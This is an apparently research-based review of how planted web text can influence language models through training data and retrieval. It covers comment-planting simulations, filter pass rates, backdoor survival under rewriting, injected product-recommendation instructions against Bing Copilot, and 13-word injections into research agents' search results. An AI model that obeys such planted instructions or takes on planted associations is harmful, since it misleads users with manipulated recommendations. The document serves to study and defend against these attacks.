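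The two percentages also have different denominators. Wikipedia's 0.067% is 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents left after filtering, whereas the 0.13% counts pages before filtering. A fairer comparison uses documents that have passed the same stages. About 15.4% of the web documents Ettinger and colleagues started with passed the rules and the language filter, and in the table 0.28% of pages pass those stages with planted text. If every comment page carried planted text, such pages would therefore be nearly 2% of the surviving documents, far more than Wikipedia's share. But a planted comment is about 50 tokens long, and the average Wikipedia document in the Olmo 3 pool has about 550, so a campaign would have to reach roughly two in five of all comment pages to match Wikipedia's amount of text. These figures are rough because the two samples come from different years.

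### Where the estimate could be wrong

HalfLife leaves out some steps that would lower the result. It starts with pages that Common Crawl has already fetched, so it doesn't include the chance that a crawler visits after the comment goes up. It also assumes that the site accepts the comment and no moderator deletes it. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have protections against automated posting that don't show in the stored page.

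The result also depends on one public pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three text extractors and then identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Public corpora differ in which extractor they use. DCLM, an open corpus on which Olmo 3's filters are modelled, uses Resiliparse, while FineWeb, another large corpus, uses Trafilatura. The benchmark *WCXB* (2026) found that Resiliparse let through much more boilerplate, such as menus and footers, than Trafilatura did (22.8% against 6.6%). Comments aren't boilerplate in the same sense, but a less selective extractor probably keeps more of them.

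Extraction tools will probably keep more text in the future. Li and colleagues obtained up to 71% more tokens by keeping every page that survived with any of the three extractors, with no loss on standard tests. *AICC* (2025) describes an extractor that uses a language model. On forums and question-and-answer pages, it scored 0.77 for matching the correct text, compared with 0.58 for the best older tool. Developers who want more conversation in their corpora have good reason to adopt such tools, which would also recover more planted posts.

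### Generated text in real archives

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds real-world evidence to the simulations by tracing text that people deliberately serve to crawlers. Some opponents of AI run "tarpits", programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Others use a service called Poison Fountain, which produces readable text and code with deliberate errors. Neither is meant to change what a model associates with a particular name, but their output has to pass through the same crawling and filtering stages as text planted to praise a product.

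The researchers found eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such text. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct generated documents from three of them. It stored none from the other five, for various reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only after a browser ran the page's code. The three addresses with stored documents all belonged to the tools' developers, so there is little evidence yet about ordinary sites that install the tools.

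The researchers searched part of FineWeb to see whether any of this text had reached a published corpus. In the two crawls they searched, Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from the maze of one tarpit, Nepenthes, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Its text was nonsense assembled from fragments of real sentences, yet FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 (2.8%) is close to the 3.0% that passed when the researchers ran archived pages from the maze through their own copy of FineWeb's filters. HalfLife relies on the same kind of reconstruction, so this match is a useful check on the method.

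They repeated the exercise with the filters of two other corpora, C4 and DCLM. The table gives the percentage of documents that survived.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

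Inclusion rates vary too widely for any single figure to describe "the web". A strict pipeline also doesn't necessarily protect against generated text. DCLM's filters kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages but 5.9% of the Nepenthes nonsense. Only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English, but language explains only a small part of the gap.

### Treating comments and sources differently

Planters can't use comments if developers remove them during extraction, which is technically easy on many pages. Trafilatura includes the comments below an article by default, but it has a documented setting that leaves them out. Graf and colleagues also suggest a milder version, in which developers keep comments but filter them separately from the article. That would stop a comment from passing the filter just because the rest of the page is well written.

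Removing comments discards a lot of useful human writing, since people use them to correct articles and answer one another's questions. On a forum, the whole page consists of posts, so it is unclear what counts as a comment. Removing comments also does not stop someone who plants text by publishing complete pages.

A broader defence uses provenance, or where a text came from. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. Unlike a filter that examines wording, this doesn't depend on the planted text looking strange. But it would also penalise many honest small blogs that allow such comments, including the articles themselves. Carlini and colleagues called any way of deciding which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

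Lists of known sources of planted text are more precise, but they are incomplete. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers watch public disclosures, because Reddit users had named three addresses whose output Common Crawl stored. But no post in their data had disclosed two other sites, run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine. Those two sites produced 4,353 of the distinct generated documents the researchers found in Common Crawl, or 88.5%, and a developer who relied on the Reddit posts would have missed them.

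Carlini and colleagues also mention consensus, which means trusting a statement only if many separate websites make it. This would defeat someone who controls one site but favor a mass campaign, which makes many sites appear to agree.

### Comparing snapshots over time

Common Crawl keeps its old archives, so a developer can compare versions of a page and flag text added since the last crawl, as Graf and colleagues propose for user comments. This would narrow the search, but it would also flag honest new comments, and Carlini and colleagues note that there is no realistic limit on how much a web page may change between visits. Waiting before using new text works for Wikipedia because editors remove bad edits in the meantime, but it doesn't help with an abandoned blog, where nobody is moderating the comments.

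The comparison would also have to come early, before the pipeline removes near-duplicates. When Ettinger and colleagues found a group of nearly identical documents, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a long article gains one short comment between two crawls, its two versions will probably fall into the same group, and the pipeline will keep the version with the comment. If a moderator deletes the comment before a later crawl, the clean version will replace it.

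A sudden increase in similar text across many sites would be a stronger sign of planted text than a change to one page. If praise of Tarnwick kettles appeared on thousands of unrelated blogs within a month, a developer could investigate even if each comment seemed ordinary. Product launches and news stories cause similar bursts, so a person would still have to judge the cause.

### Deduplication and paraphrase

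Deduplication removes a lot of text, but it is designed to find copies. After deleting exact copies, Ettinger and colleagues removed 23% of the remaining documents as near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers. They then deleted long passages that recurred across documents, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

These methods compare wording, so they don't count a paraphrase as a copy if it shares few exact phrases with the original. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that a home-made tarpit, an anti-AI tool on one blog, served the same few pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain, another anti-AI tool, instead writes a new text for every request, and its 14 captures were all different. A campaign that has a language model write each comment separately would also produce a new text each time.

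Developers could compare meanings instead, by turning each passage into a vector and grouping those that lie close together. But a thousand customers who like the same kettle also write passages with similar meanings. Keeping only one passage from each group would remove true information about how common an opinion is, along with any false impression a campaign created.

### Quality filters and fact checks

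Quality filters usually combine simple rules with a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to score text that resembles helpful answers and good explanations above ordinary web pages. They favoured high-scoring documents when they assembled the corpus, so a planted passage on a high-scoring page could appear in it more than once.

Such a score is a poor guide to whether a text is true. Three people checked 158 of Poison Fountain's texts for Zhang, Jiang and colleagues and found errors in 69.6%. Yet DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain text highly enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The text reads like technical documentation, which the classifier tends to score well. When other filters removed it, they did so mainly because of that same style, and they treated genuine manuals similarly.

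Filtering did little to separate poisoned code from clean code. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of Poison Fountain samples with defects was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The filters also kept examples from three published poisoning attacks at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts.

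A developer could have a language model look for errors directly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried this with six models and compared the results with the human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human checkers scored 0.92 against one another. Better models may close this gap, though using a capable model to read trillions of tokens would be expensive. Even a better model would find no error in a comment that only expresses a preference for one kettle over another.

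Developers can target promotional writing more directly. Ettinger and colleagues removed documents from their collection of academic PDFs if spam or search-optimisation words made up more than 0.4% of the text. A rule like this catches crude advertising but can miss a plausible customer review, which contains few such words.

### Rewriting by another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text that has already passed the filters. They planted four kinds of text in several hundred documents and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

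| Planted text | What they looked for | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | Random characters and trigger | 1.2% |
| Backdoor that repeats instructions | Exact repetition and trigger | 1.0% |
| Backdoor for harmful requests | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Backdoor for harmful requests | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Preference between two products or companies | The claim | 65.3% |

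Rewriting is therefore a good defence against backdoors that depend on an exact string. In the harmful-request case, most of the answers survived, but without the trigger they no longer formed the attacker's backdoor. A claim that one company is better than another doesn't depend on an exact string, and about two-thirds of these claims survived. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the 0.13% would fall to roughly 0.09%.

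Rewriting could even help a planter in some cases. Developers who are short of text may rewrite one page several times, and each version would repeat the surviving claim in different words. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, this variety helped a model apply a false claim more widely. Graf and colleagues rewrote each document only once, so their test doesn't show how large this effect would be. They also asked for a faithful paraphrase. A developer might remove more planted text by telling the rewriting model to leave out product recommendations and unsupported opinions.

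### A developer that filtered propaganda

When the Latvian company Tilde built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, it went beyond general quality filters and removed text for its political content. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that they did this because Russian state-controlled media spread propaganda that pollutes the public web and, through it, the systems that learn from it. The best-known case of this concern is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites.

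Bergmanis and colleagues first removed pages from websites that authorities in the European Union have banned for spreading propaganda or false information. Latvia's media regulator, for example, publishes a list of the sites it has restricted. This filter relies on decisions that a public body has already made and that others can inspect, but it catches only publishers that somebody has identified.

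When they examined what was left, they still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together in them. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

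Deleting whole topics solves the paraphrase problem, because a new wording of the same message still falls under the same topic. But it also deletes accurate reporting. An independent Russian journalist who disproves a false story about the war uses much the same vocabulary as the people who spread it, so the filter removes both articles. This leaves the model with less Russian text of any kind on these subjects. By the mention-share rule, a small amount of propaganda that survives the filter or arrives later could then have more influence than it would have had in the full corpus.

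The method suits a developer who can accept having little Russian text about recent history. It would be a poor fit for the kettle problem, because it would mean deleting everything about kitchen appliances. The second step also covered only Russian, so the lists of banned sites were the only filter on the same messages in English or German.

For general filtering, Bergmanis and colleagues looked at the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and excluded poor or unsafe sources. This check can expose a large propaganda site, but it can't reveal comments scattered over thousands of small ones. Their deduplication also had a gap for English. They compared runs of five words to find repeated paragraphs, but the English data were too large for this, so they relied on whatever the original corpus builders had done.

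### What large developers disclose

Olmo 3 is unusual because outsiders can run its filters and search its data. This made HalfLife possible, but it also helps attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more typical and describes the process only in outline. It states that the web data came from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl, 245 billion pages in all, and that removing exact copies left 97 billion. The usual filtering rules, at their usual settings, discarded a lot of good technical writing, so the developers separated technical subjects early and treated them differently. They used no quality classifier on mathematics pages. Assuming that every large developer applies the filters in HalfLife may therefore lead to overestimates of how much text is filtered out in some subjects.

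Buying web data from suppliers adds another unknown, because a supplier's crawler may reach pages that Common Crawl's does not. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, companies that run commercial crawlers, including AI companies, don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store, so outsiders can't tell whether their inclusion rate for a planted comment is closer to 4%, a tenth of that or several times as much. The companies could find out without posting anything on a real site, because Graf and colleagues have published the code for HalfLife, and a developer could run the same simulated insertions through its own private filters.

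## How far does the comparison with search engine optimisation hold?

Baldur Bjarnason based his warning about ChatGPT on search engines, which people have manipulated for money for decades. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping web pages, and the links between them, so that a search engine ranks them higher. Much of it is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title. The dishonest kind resembles planting text for a language model. The comparison is useful for predicting who would try this and why, but less useful for understanding how the attack would work. It has also led people to describe some cases as poisoned training data when they involved no training.

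### How people manipulate rankings

Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page contained the words of a query, so people filled their pages with those words. Google's current spam policies forbid this practice, which is called keyword stuffing.

Links are harder to fake than words. Google's original method, PageRank, treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. On a web of $N$ pages, the score of page $p$ is

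$$R(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{R(q)}{L(q)}$$

The sum runs over the pages $q$ that link to $p$, $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to raise other pages' scores by linking to them. If 100 farm pages each link only to the same target, the formula gives the target 86 times the score of a page that nobody links to. If the target links back to the farm pages and nowhere else, part of its score returns to it through their links, and the figure rises to about 310. Google now uses many other signals and forbids pages that exist only to link to one another.

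Google also took the words of a link as evidence of what the linked page was about, so coordinated linking could tie a phrase to a page that didn't contain it. In a prank known as a Google bomb, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until a search for the phrase returned that page first. In January 2007, Google announced a better analysis of links, after which such searches typically returned articles about the prank (Google, 2007). eWeek's *Googlebombs Away* quotes Google's Matt Cutts, who explained that the pranks had been a low priority because they usually involved phrases "well off the beaten path".

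### Data voids

Obscure search phrases are easy to capture because few pages compete for them. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use the term "data voids" for search terms with little or no relevant material, or only bad material. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the top results for it were pages that weather and property sites generate for every town. A new website with a little SEO could easily have joined them on the first page of results. Later pages matter much less, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the next page.

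A data void can suddenly attract many searches. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied the town's name to "Antifa", and the false link appeared in search results and in Bing's or Google's suggested searches. Manipulators can also prompt the searches themselves by publishing pages about an obscure phrase and then encouraging people to look it up.

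Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages doesn't solve the problem, because new ones can take their place as long as nobody has written anything better.

### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of manipulation exploit a system that treats quantity as evidence. A link farm imitates many people recommending a page, and a thousand planted paragraphs imitate many people who like a kettle. In both cases, rare phrases take little effort to manipulate. A data void is a phrase with few clean mentions, so by the mention-share rule a few planted ones can make up most of the total.

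One page can come top in a search for a phrase that has no other results, but a model usually can't recall a claim that only a few training documents make. Data voids in breaking news should also matter less for training, because reporters have written about the event at length by the time a developer builds a corpus. But their corrections repeat the false claim to deny it, and Golebiewski and boyd note that headlines that do this can help to spread a rumour.

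Spammers were automating their writing long before chatbots existed. Google's rules against "scaled content abuse" cover large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a program wrote them, and mention spreading the pages over several sites to hide the scale. The rules depend on the publisher's purpose, which is as hard to infer from a web page as from a training corpus.

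Spammers also use the reputations of other people's sites. Google forbids buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, a tactic similar to Carlini and colleagues' use of lapsed domains in image datasets. Google also forbids forum comments that carry promotional links. Comments planted to influence training similarly rely on the host page.

In both settings, spammers and the people who filter them out adapt to each other. White nationalists moved to a different phrase after news coverage filled one void they were exploiting. Someone planting text in training data could also change their wording once a developer had learned to recognise it, but they would first need to find out that the old wording had failed.

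### Where it breaks down

A search engine keeps a separate entry for each page, so if Google decides that a page is spam, it can lower the page's rank or drop it, which directly changes the search results. In training, each passage slightly changes parameters that all the other text changes too. A developer who discovers a planted passage afterwards therefore has no entry to delete, and has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch without the passage.

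Someone doing SEO can change a page, check its rank a few days later and try again. People even automate these checks, which Google's rules forbid. Someone planting text in training data has to wait for a crawler to collect it, a developer to train on that crawl and the finished model to be released. This can take years, as it did for Olmo 3's Wikipedia text. Even then, a more favourable answer about Tarnwick kettles could come from the campaign, from honest reviews or from a change in post-training, and an outsider has no clean baseline for comparison. The planter could test the text on small open models, but Graf and colleagues' results suggest that what works on a small base model may have little effect on a finished assistant.

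Links also matter much less for training data than for search. They may help a crawler find a page, but the filters described for Olmo 3 select pages by language, repetition, wording and style, not by how many sites link to them. A link farm full of thin text could therefore raise a page's rank in search without adding anything to a corpus. Each of a thousand comments on obscure blogs would add to the corpus if it passed the filters, even though none would ever rank in search.

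Another difference is that a partly successful poisoning campaign still gains something. By the mention-share rule, even a small share of the mentions shifts the model's probabilities a little, whereas a site ranked just below the first page of search results gets almost no visitors.

### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had invented. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as real. Some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, but gave it more credence for a while after Germain added that it was not satire.

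The chatbots used retrieval, searching the web when someone asked a question and adding Germain's page to their prompts. Their parameters did not change, since no developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) wrongly presented the case as an example of training-data poisoning.

The case fits the older idea of a data void very well. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search figures for the topic were a flat line, so Germain had almost no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider did have competition when she published a page about winning a later contest, and the chatbot kept naming Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this mainly to the other pages that by then mentioned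 his win, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

Companies have more to gain from this than journalists do. Germain cited a study which found that ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own list in which the company ranked itself first about 44% of the time.

### When every seller does it

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested how much a seller could gain by writing for the model instead of the customer. They listed invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot with search, to choose between them and real cameras from Nikon or Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time. Adding text that told the model to recommend it raised the rate to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

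The experiment left out the hard part of SEO, which is getting a page found, because the researchers named their website in the question to make sure Bing would find it. The results therefore show what a page can do once the model reads it. The attack could also be on a different page from the product it promoted. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, but in 80% of the successful cases the answer didn't mention the page containing the attack. It worked best on the last page the model read, whereas ordinary SEO aims for first place.

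Nestaas and colleagues then let up to four competing sellers attack at once. The result was a prisoner's dilemma: each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone attacks than when no one does. The table gives an invented example with two kettle makers, Tarnwick and Oskell. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that recommend Tarnwick, then the percentage that recommend Oskell.

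| | Oskell plays fair | Oskell attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick plays fair | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Tarnwick attacks | 70, 20 | 30, 30 |

Tarnwick and Oskell each gain by attacking, whatever the other does. But if both attack, each is recommended in 30% of answers instead of 50%, and the remaining 40% recommend neither. In the real experiment, Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers accessed through the search service Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

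Rival campaigns aimed at training would probably cancel out instead. Suppose 1,000 clean passages compare the two kettles and half of them favour each. If Tarnwick's maker plants 1,000 more in its favour, Tarnwick's share rises to 75%. If Oskell's maker does the same, Tarnwick's share returns to 50%, and neither maker has gained anything from the money it spent. Neither could easily see what the other was doing, so each might start a campaign just because it feared the other's.

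Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported their attacks in March 2024, but telling a model to ignore instructions on web pages would not stop every version of the attack. Nestaas and colleagues found that models also favour text that closely matches the user's request, which is the kind of text ordinary SEO advice encourages. For example, a page that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" does well when someone asks for exactly that.

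### Thirteen words on somebody else's page

A seller without a high-ranking page can comment on someone else's. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this with research agents, programs that run many searches on a question and write a report with sources. They gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved belonged to sites where users post the content, mostly Reddit. The same few pages kept coming up for different questions on a topic, so an attacker wouldn't need to guess anyone's exact wording.

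The researchers used a program that intercepted the search results and inserted about 13 words into the short extract from one user-posted page, so they didn't have to post anything online. The added words promoted an invented product or business. For each system and topic, the researchers chose the page that came up most often.

| System | Altered extract reached the agent | Report named the invention, when it did | Report named the invention, overall |
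|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the middle column, 38–51%, but the last column better describes what an attacker could expect. Even those figures apply only if the comment stays up and appears in the extract. When the agents instead read full Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them, 18–31% of reports named the invention.

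The results varied widely by topic. Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% of reports when the altered extract reached it, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. For STORM, the figures were 100% and 0%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that the model is more likely to discount claims about unknown currencies. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so stronger models may behave differently.

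The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false content on the real web. Instead, they counted citations and found that 12.1% of those from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to user-posted pages, against 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent. If the OpenAI system's citations reflect what it reads, this kind of attack would have far fewer opportunities there.

### Which route is cheaper?

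The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that planting text for pretraining may take more effort than influencing a model through retrieval. Planting text means publishing many samples, then hoping that they reach the corpus and that their effect on the model lasts. With retrieval, a single page that ranks well is enough, because the model fetches it and puts it in its own prompt. His example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people could manipulate very quickly through pages it found by searching.

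The experiments support him on the effort required. At the HalfLife rates, making half of a small brand's mentions favourable would take about 24,000 comments. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used a single comment to get an invented name into between a fifth and a third of reports. These outcomes aren't equivalent, but the difference in the number of comments is enormous, because a planted comment in a prompt competes with perhaps a dozen other pages rather than with every mention of the brand in the corpus.

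However, retrieval is also easier to repair, because an operator can block a page or a whole site and the next answer will no longer draw on it. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight user-posted sites in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They believe the score misses much of what readers would lose, such as first-hand experience. Finer filters did badly. The altered extracts were more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removes improbable text would discard the genuine posts first.

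Operators can also change the mix of pages without judging any of them false. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models shifted towards the favoured side. The researchers then gave each model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and told it to avoid bias. This moved the average stance 0.11 to 0.35 closer to neutral on a scale from −1 to +1, without any change to the models or the search program.

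Google has been using its existing powers in the same way. On 15 May 2026 it clarified that its spam rules also cover AI answers in search (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*). *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October, Google's AI answers were citing lists in which a company ranks itself first 38% less often. Of the answers that did cite such a list, 83% left out the company that had written it, so the lists helped their makers less than the citations suggest. Comments are harder to police, because a search engine that removed every Reddit thread with one dishonest comment would lose a lot of good answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the study of research agents as a reason Google will struggle to enforce its rule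 at the source.

A developer has no equally quick remedy for a trained association. Instruction tuning weakened planted associations in some experiments but not in others, and none of these experiments involved trying to erase one known claim, so it is uncertain how hard that would be. Until a developer removes the association, it affects every answer on the subject, including those the model gives without searching, and it persists in any copies that people have downloaded. Poisoning training data costs more than search engine optimisation and is less certain to work, but its effects could last longer.

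A planter can target both retrieval and training with the same page, because a page written for retrieval stays on the web, where a crawler may later collect it for training. Germain's page and the many articles about it could both end up in a corpus, and a future chatbot might then describe the championship without searching, though probably as a hoax. A user couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the chatbot had retrieved the information or learned it in training. Audits that ask chatbots about claims from the Pravda network have the same problem.

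## Has text published on the web already shifted deployed models?

Text published on the web has probably already shifted deployed models, although the best evidence concerns text that nobody appears to have planted for that purpose. Chinese newspapers have long printed articles that the government scripted for human readers, and commercial models now answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The evidence is weaker for the Pravda network, which many researchers suspect of writing for machines, and for a group of volunteers who edit Wikipedia. In all three cases, the text is in collections that developers draw on. It is harder to show that models memorised the text, and harder still to show that it changed their answers.

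### Scripted news in a training corpus

In May 2026, Waight and colleagues published six linked studies in *Nature*, five of them about Chinese state media. They started with 530,694 articles that newspapers had published on the central government's orders and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They looked for traces of these articles in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

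Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word runs was at least 0.2. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% contained copied text, and the other 95%. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

Most of the matching documents were web pages with a passage or two of official wording, not reprints. Only 12% came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official sites, as Tilde did with sanctioned Russian ones, would therefore have left most of this text in the training data.

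The share of documents within a subject matters more for shifting an association than the share of the whole corpus. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. These figures come close to measuring the share of mentions, but a match shows only that a document repeats official wording, not that it praises anyone. They probably understate state influence in general, since the match rate was higher for a larger collection of ordinary state news.

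A government, unlike a kettle maker, can also raise its share of mentions by removing what other people write. By the mention-share rule, a claim found in 2% of 1,000 clean mentions needs 960 planted mentions to reach half. If a censor first deletes 900 of the 1,000 and the 2% stays the same, the claim needs only 96. Waight and colleagues add that state outlets often publish their articles online for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers or are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

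### From the corpus to the model

Nobody outside the companies can search the corpora behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the researchers used the completion test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They tested the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state text from the rest of CulturaX. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, allowing for small differences in wording. They did no better on common phrases from ordinary web pages, which were more predictable, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

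This is good evidence that the models had trained on the wording. It doesn't measure how much state media they had memorised, because the researchers chose the phrases a model was most likely to have memorised.

To test how such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. They then gave each copy the same instruction tuning in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the training had not changed a copy, its answers would be judged more favourable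 about 50% of the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy of the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Part of that shift came simply from training on more Chinese text, because all three kinds of text pushed the answers that way. Scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones about similar events, which is better evidence than the 80% figure.

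Some answers clearly differed. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Conditions were also unusually good for the scripted text, which had little earlier Chinese text to compete with and came late in training, when less further training remained to weaken its effect. Waight and colleagues make the second point and don't claim that their set-up resembles commercial training.

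Still, the shift survived instruction tuning, whereas instruction tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. The shift may have survived because the tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese. The effect of the scripted articles depended heavily on language. It carried over strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, which shares fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

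### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state media in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants made blinded comparisons of paired answers, with each pair translated into a single language. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

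The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

In both companies' model families, the gap was wider in the larger model. If training text caused the gap, commercial post-training does not remove such effects more thoroughly in larger models, though Graf and colleagues' results might have suggested it would. The gap also appeared with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Retrieval can't explain Claude's results, because Anthropic added web search only in March 2025, after these tests.

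The difference between the languages is real, but its cause is inferred. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without scripted news. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese. And the comparison can't show which language gets more accurate answers, since English text has its own biases.

Two details favour the researchers' explanation. The models' answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, so the models were not simply more positive in Chinese. But several were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

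The language of a model's training text may not reliably indicate its politics. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When asked questions in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most. They found that the corpus's make-up and the prompt's format mattered more than a model's intended country.

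#### Thirty-seven countries

The last of the six studies looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's media should supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked models about each country in its own language and in English, then compared the difference between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

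For countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government and institutions than answers in English. Local-language answers about countries with the freest press were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly more critical. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so it isn't explained by some languages producing warmer answers in general.

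This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways that could affect what their citizens write online. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where they traced the same text from the corpus to the models, but for the 37 other countries they have evidence of only the final step.

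#### Intent and newer models

Nothing suggests that the Chinese government wrote these articles for language models. The scripted ones date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional", though they worry that governments will now seek it. The result therefore shows what a state can do with more than half a million scripted articles, years of repetition and control over competing text, but it is weak evidence of what a kettle maker could do with a few thousand comments.

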